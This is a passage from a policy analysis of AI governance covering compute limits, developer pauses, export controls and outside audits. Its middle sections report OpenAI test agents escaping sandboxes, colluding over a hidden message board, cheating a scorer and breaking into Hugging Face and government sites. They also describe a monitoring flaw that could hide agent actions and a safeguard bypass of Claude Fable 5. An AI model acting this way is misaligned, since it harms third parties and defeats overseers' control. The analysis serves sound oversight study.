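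A location check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, although it couldn't show what the chip was computing. An owner could disconnect the chip, but it would then fail its next check, which would prompt an inspection. Bills in the US Senate would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat.

Older chips are less likely to support location checks. However, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip supported the checks, then after one year the chips sold before the change would make up 40% of all compute ever sold, and after two years 16%. Authorities could therefore bring most compute under such a system quite quickly. But the old chips would continue to work, and that 16% would still amount to millions of H100-equivalents.

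### Two proposals for limiting compute

Some people want to use compute to limit AI everywhere, including in the countries that lead its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the compute used in V4 Pro's main training stage. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

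To enforce this, the treaty would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Owners of existing chips above that limit would have to declare them and move them to facilities that inspectors could check. People could keep smaller numbers of chips and continue to use existing AI applications. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster just below the limit couldn't do much prohibited training.

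Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His proposal would ban training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, twice the largest known run, or running a system at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to account for the compute they used, and security features in the chips would help to enforce the limits, for instance by requiring owners to renew their permission to use the chips. This would work best for new chips, and inspectors would have to rely more on records for old ones.

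Efficiency gains are a serious problem for both plans. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will fit within the treaty's limit in about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. But inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as hardware, and Sastry and colleagues targeted compute partly because people are much harder to monitor.

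The chips that are already unaccounted for are a problem for the treaty in particular. The number of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would fill about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. China could find many of them if it wanted to, since most are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres. Other countries would have to trust that it had declared them all, and the United States would have to open its own data centres to comparable inspection.

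Neither plan has the political support it needs, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the American rule on rented chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The American and Chinese governments will find it hard to set up joint inspections while they are using chips against each other. But they control or influence most of the supply chain and most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would need few other members to have a large effect.

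Sastry and colleagues support some governance of compute but warn that it can expose private data and concentrate power in the hands of whoever decides who gets chips. They recommend exempting small-scale computing. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal suppliers and countries with less oversight. The smuggling figures support his argument in the case of chips. He still wants to use hardware to enforce rules, by having open models run on chips that can verify compliance with safety rules.

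### Why running is harder to control than training

A compute limit that stops a large training run may barely restrict the use of agents. At umans.ai's measured speed of 38 tokens per second, a K3 agent uses about 8×10^12 FLOP per second to generate its output. Aguirre's limit on the compute used to run AI would allow about 12 million such agents at once, or more than a million if reading text made each agent need ten times as much compute. The limit would restrict a single very large system or a very large group of agents, but not a criminal running a hundred agents.

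The draft treaty is much stricter, but it would still allow some strong agents. vLLM's guide to running K3 uses 16 H200s, which is right at the treaty's limit because an H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. The American rule on rented chips has a similar gap, since its limit of about 750 H100s would be enough for 23 copies of K3, each serving several agents.

Chip export controls also hold China back less in running models than in training them. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei chips, and it went back to Nvidia. When a model generates text, speed often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Huawei's Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory speed for the money as Nvidia's B300.

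Training a model requires a developer to keep thousands of chips together for weeks or months, which gives authorities time to find the site and cut off its supply. After training, the model can run in any number of places on chips that people already own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right points in the chain. Compute is one of those points for controlling large groups of strong agents, but to stop a single agent, a government would have to recover chips already in offices and homes.

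## Whether the leading developers hold back and control their own agents

If an agent runs on a closed model, the developer can stop it by cutting off the model, without anyone having to recover chips. Premise B3 is that the few developers who hold the strongest models can control them. This restricts agents only if the developers are willing to hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and if their controls work when used. The events of 2026 tested both conditions, most thoroughly at OpenAI.

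### Pledges, pauses and a withheld model

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, much as the leader in the race model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

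The change is defensible because if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one ends up with the strongest agents. But Anthropic is least likely to have a significant lead when developers are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

Both companies nevertheless paused some training later in the year. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer. OpenAI held back more than once.

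| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error training of its latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks | Some other research, under new security rules |
| Its largest planned run of such training | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
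| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's escape to the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Attacks by its own agents on its defences |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Problems in internal tests | Still withheld on 18 November | The release of GPT-6.2 in November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer measures. When OpenAI restarted the large run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

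Accounts of the September pause differ on the trigger. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. But OpenAI, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), blamed a model in training that had found a way out of an environment with no live internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, once OpenAI itself had decided that its safeguards were good enough.

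OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The model was to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in early September. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests found problems with the model's safety and with how well it kept to authorised tasks.

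OpenAI had been willing to give up a particular model, but it kept selling more capable agents. Soon afterwards, in November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of agents' work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI rated the new model's hacking risk "critical", the company's top level, and it was the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

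The two training pauses were short, totalling 25 days. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every four months, losing 25 days would make the tasks a developer's models can handle about 13% shorter than otherwise. The real loss was probably smaller because much of the work continued. The lasting burdens of monitoring and security may matter more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and says its security work has seriously delayed research.

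All of these steps also followed an incident or a bad test result, when caution was in the company's own interest. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. A harder test of a company's willingness to hold back would be a model that works as intended and sells well, but is dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI faced a version of this with GPT-6 Astra, and initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers while selling access to the rest.

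Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for AI development to slow down. In the earlier example of two developers, each would be better off if both held back, but each still rushes unless something penalises rushing. The companies' conduct fits that pattern fairly well, because they pause when their own agents cause trouble and otherwise keep going while asking for a slowdown.

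### The attack on Hugging Face

Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop it from acting inside the company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face's servers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, already available to customers in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

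The agents were taking a hacking test in sandboxes, computer environments isolated from the internet and from the rest of the company's systems. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents found unknown flaws in a program that the sandboxes shared, used the flaws to reach the internet and looked for material to help them pass the test. They eventually gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

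Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. A Spanish summary of the investigation, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 of them joined the attack.

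OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. Customers want both qualities in an agent that has to finish a long job unsupervised, so a developer can't train them away without making its products worse.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared program, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the program offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through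 a different flaw.

OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the misbehaving agents, and on 20 July the staff connected the agents with the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its incident responders hadn't understood what the message board was for.

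Some of these failures are ordinary, and better procedures can fix them. They still count against B3, because being able to switch a model off only helps if the developer realises that it should. In June, OpenAI's staff had found the right test and could have stopped it, but let it run.

### Other break-ins and the time to discovery

OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That count is a poor measure of how serious the actions were. At the US Department of Education, agents found access keys for government data but gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents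 apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language site.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. ETV Bharat lists Google among the companies affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier in July by exploiting unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's September escape involved configuration errors. Developers therefore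 need to configure their systems correctly every time, even if their agents are no better at hacking than the previous ones.

At least three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's breaches and its disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the summer incidents on federal websites in late September. A company may discover a breach well before announcing it, so these intervals are upper limits on how long discovery took.

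OpenAI now detects escapes much faster. In the September escape, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it designed the system.

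Even a quick response leaves agents time to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A group of 1,200 agents could do 1,200 hours of work in that hour. If the replay is right, a pause within an hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, but it would be too late to prevent an action that takes seconds, such as publishing a stolen password.

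Monitoring can also miss what agents do. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

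### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its most capable models in an offline copy of part of the web, where they can practise browsing without affecting real sites. Before resuming training in October, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out. A few services were still connected to the outside for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and restricted the network further. It says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

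This exercise supports both sides. The company found the weaknesses before another model in training could use them, and did so with agents that outsiders don't have. But it found many even after spending two months strengthening its defences, and it can't know how many remain.

Complete physical separation from the internet would be safer but more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts the extra security would justify the cost.

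Isolation can't be the main control once an agent is sold, because customers pay for agents that can use real websites and accounts. OpenAI then relies more on training, monitoring and limits on what the agent can access. The company says it can't yet fully rely on training to prevent harm, which is why it isolates models during research. A model like GPT-6 Astra must now pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

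### What test runs can show

Testers can measure how often agents overstep without waiting for an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The number of runs is more useful than the number of actions, because an agent that oversteps once may be more likely to do so again in the same run. The true rate under the same conditions is probably between 5% and 14%, allowing only for sampling error.

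A test like this can show that agents overstep often enough to matter to someone who runs thousands of them, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. The measured rate may be too high if testers chose unusually tempting situations, or too low if agents recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

A test that finds no unsanctioned actions does not show that a model never takes them. Even if none of the 122 runs had contained one, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4%. OpenAI reported a clean result for GPT-6 Astra on a test based on the July incident. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs that told it to develop attacks, while Astra never did. Developers have to repeat such tests for each new version. OpenAI called Astra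 its "most aligned model to date", but within a month it had reportedly shelved the next version over problems with authorisation.

Rates per run also treat agents as independent. If 1,200 isolated agents each had an 8% chance of overstepping, about 100 would do so. In July, about 700 joined the attack, helped by a message board where agents shared passwords and techniques. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but a rate that looks safe for one agent may not hold for a group. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, but this didn't stop the others.

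### What outside reviewers can see and stop

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers. METR and Redwood provided the main independent account of the July attack. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader on LessWrong objected to the restrictive terms. He wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies wouldn't agree.

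Some reviewers now work inside the companies. These "embedded evaluators" can look for problems before an incident, but their access and their right to publish vary.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI had removed |
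| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Findings that Anthropic has approved |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that this lets outsiders check evidence the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers.

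Reviewers in these arrangements can report a problem, but the published terms don't let them stop a training run or a release. Their influence depends on whether the company acts on what they find or fears what they will publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer review, while the public got only a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's later terms are better because they don't let it veto METR's findings, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back may still hesitate to embarrass the company.

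The White House accord extends the idea to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and promised, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so outsiders can see only what a company agrees to show them and can't stop anything it does.

It may still help with competition, because a company that pays for reviews and gives up some secrecy has less to fear if its rivals have promised to do the same. But nobody can penalise a rival that breaks its promise, and the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models haven't signed.

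Illinois has gone further with an audit law. A legal duty can prevent a company from ending a review when the findings become awkward. But an audit mainly checks whether a company has followed its procedures, usually some time afterwards. In July, agents needed only three days to break into Hugging Face and take what they were looking for. An auditor might have found the ignored warnings from May and June if the audit had taken place between those warnings and the attack.

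Legal duties may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law, covers released models but covers internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the July attack.

### Few developers and closed models

Oversight is easier to organise when there are few developers. Six companies can sign one accord, and the nonprofit METR can send staff to two of the most important ones. If thousands of companies trained models this strong, METR could review only a tiny fraction of them.

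A developer can have every control point that B3 relies on and still lose control of its agents, as OpenAI did in July. It held the weights, controlled the servers and had written the test, but its agents escaped. The concentration of computing power may even have made the attack worse, because OpenAI could run more than a thousand strong agents at once, which few others could afford. It had also connected the agents' sandboxes to the same flawed program.

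The main reply is that people could trace and halt these agents because the models were closed. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the hacking test, and within five days it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It could also retrieve the agents' records, which let METR and Redwood reconstruct what the agents had done. Nobody could have done all this for agents running on downloaded weights. Investigators might have traced such an attack to particular machines and switched them off, but other people could have kept running the model.

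This reply is right about stopping an agent, but it depends on someone noticing in time. OpenAI didn't stop the hacking test until a week after the attack had ended. Tracing the agents also required help from the victim, Hugging Face, which recognised stolen passwords and an OpenAI server name from its own investigation. OpenAI also missed another version from the same family of models at first, and reported on 29 July that it had shut that version down.

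Developers have more direct control over the agents they sell. OpenAI's monitors can now interrupt a customer's agent when it appears to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue, but an agent that uses the model through OpenAI's API stops. The monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time, but they also give customers some protection from their own agents' mistakes. A firm that hosts a model itself has to provide its own protection.

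## Whether governments can stop or withdraw a model

If developers won't hold back on their own, a government could order them to. Premise B4 is that governments can control the release of models. In June 2026, the US government forced a developer to withdraw a closed model that was already on sale. In October, China proposed a licensing system that could stop developers from publishing weights.

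### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

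On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
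| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 was available for only about three of its first 22 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States, regained access to Mythos 5 early.

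The order is good evidence for B4 as it applies to closed models. One letter removed a model from the market worldwide within hours, without a new law or a court case. The government didn't need Anthropic's agreement, and by the government's account Anthropic had already refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. This was possible because customers could use the model only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran.

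Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government to get the controls lifted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic will let government testers try future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before release.

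The government also limited a release that month without issuing an order. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Such a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's model.

### What the order prevented

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two incompatible accounts of how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put sales before safety. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities.

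Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's family of open-weight models, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the public hasn't seen Amazon's report. But four members of Congress from both parties raised the same concern in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking the Commerce Department whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

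If Anthropic is right, the order withdrew an ability that anyone could get by downloading an open-weight model. The government could still reasonably have feared that someone who had found a minor bypass of Fable's safeguards would soon find a larger one and reach the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model had. That would be a reason to act on a minor bypass, but it would apply equally to any closed model with similar abilities behind its safeguards, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others.

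### Whether access to a model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation by sending a company an "is informed" letter, like the one sent to Anthropic.

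The main legal question is whether Anthropic's customers receive any technology. A customer sends a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this isn't a release of technology, citing a 2016 rule under which potential access alone doesn't count. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

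The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a customer who collects enough answers can train a model with some of the same abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this with how the law treats ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rule on releases to foreigners covers only the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make a program controlled technology, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a model controlled technology either.

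Another theory is that an individual answer could be controlled technology, for example if it contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the theory would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

The powers the department cited also fit the order badly. One concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered Canadians and Britons too.

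The customer that sued, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, dropped its case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government still has this power, which it has used once and which no court has ruled on.

The legal case would probably be stronger against an American developer that was about to publish its weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and publication would send them abroad. The case weakens once the weights are public, because the export rules exempt widely disseminated software. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication, for legal as well as technical reasons.

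### The cost to other users

Legion is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. It told the court that the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This is the plaintiff's own account, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. Still, a company whose agents call a particular model automatically can't always switch to another quickly, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the order could interrupt such systems even where all the users were American.

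The order was meant to improve security, but it cut off the UK AI Security Institute's access to both models while the institute was evaluating their safety. Scientific American reported that dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they said could slow the people who find and fix software flaws.

Much of this disruption came from how the government worded the order. It barred users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, so Anthropic had to exclude everyone. The letter of 26 June instead listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and allowed their foreign staff to use it too. A government can enforce such a list quickly only if the model has few customers.

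### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, architecture or training methods if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
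- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten.

At present the second condition matters more than the first. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with over 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A developer could stay under this limit by making its model slightly smaller. The third condition is harder to avoid because it covers rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, amount of use, training efficiency and safety, and the draft doesn't name an official ranking. A developer might therefore need a licence for having one of the ten safest models.

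The draft has separate rules for agents. It would ban the export of high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that exporting other agents could require a licence, depending on how well they plan, use tools and operate computer systems, and how often they succeed. These criteria describe an agent much better than training compute does. But the rules would limit only exports, so Chinese users could continue to run the same agents.

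The Chinese draft and the American order are almost opposites in what they control.

| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two, by name | Any that meets one of the conditions |
| Foreigners' use on the developer's servers | Needs a licence | Free |
| Export of weights | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, with fast approval for open releases |
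| Models already released | Withdrawn | Unaffected if the weights are public |

The difference reflects the governments' different aims. The American government restricted the use of Fable 5 because it worried about what foreigners could do with it. China mainly wants to keep valuable technology from leaving the country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, presents the draft as a way to protect national security and prevent the loss of core technologies. A foreigner who uses a hosted model learns little about how it works, so the draft doesn't restrict such services. Its conditions for large models don't include a safety test.

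### Registration and the reason to publish early

Part of the Chinese system took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration gives the ministry information and is separate from a licence.

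It is unclear whether a developer has to register before posting weights online. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a developer with a strong model almost ready has a reason to publish it before the final rules take effect. The draft could therefore temporarily increase releases of the technology it covers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a few weeks after the announcement. This shows that the interim system didn't stop the strongest open-weight releases, but not that Moonshot hurried.

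Even the final rules might change little. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised to clear open-source AI as soon as a developer files its application. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied that it was unclear what this promise would mean in practice. He also warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent the release of Chinese developers' best open-weight models through foreign cloud companies.

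The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals. The registration requirement remains in force. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. That seems right, because officials who approve every application today could start refusing them without changing the rule.

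### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models, unless the models are very capable. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to document how they built and tested them, give information to firms that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

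The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. The largest Chinese training runs exceed this threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro is borderline, because the main stage of its training fell just short of the threshold and later stages count towards the total. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

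The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

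The European Commission could do to a closed model in Europe roughly what the American government did in June, with the advantage of having written grounds for acting. It could also make the developer of an open-weight model stop distributing the weights, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so the duty to test before release matters more for these models. That duty is effective with developers that want European customers, but much less so with a developer that gives its model away and has no business in Europe to lose.

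### Banning Chinese models or testing all models

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies responded with a letter supporting open weights. They argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

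The Hugging Face break-in that month gives some support to the last claim, because the company had to use open-weight models to investigate it. Nvidia, which profits from open models, has similarly argued that security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that he had never wanted to ban open-weight models. He considered the proposed ban useless against misuse, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In his view, it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. The objection is convincing, since criminals could still download the same models.

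Amodei rejected the letter's claims about safeguards and defenders. His example was biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Hacking may be different, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. It is therefore hard to argue that openness favours attackers or defenders in general.

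Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He argues that regulators should use tests to measure how much extra risk an open model poses, rather than decide this in advance.

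The proposal formally treats open and closed models equally, but the test would be harder to pass for open models. The developer of a closed model could pass by showing that its safeguards work, and could correct the model later if they failed. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model was safe even after someone had removed its safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with filters, but if it had published the weights, anyone could have used the abilities of Mythos 5. A serious test would therefore stop the open release of some models that companies could still sell as a service. This would benefit Anthropic commercially, though the tests would also apply to its own products.

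### The objection from concentrated power

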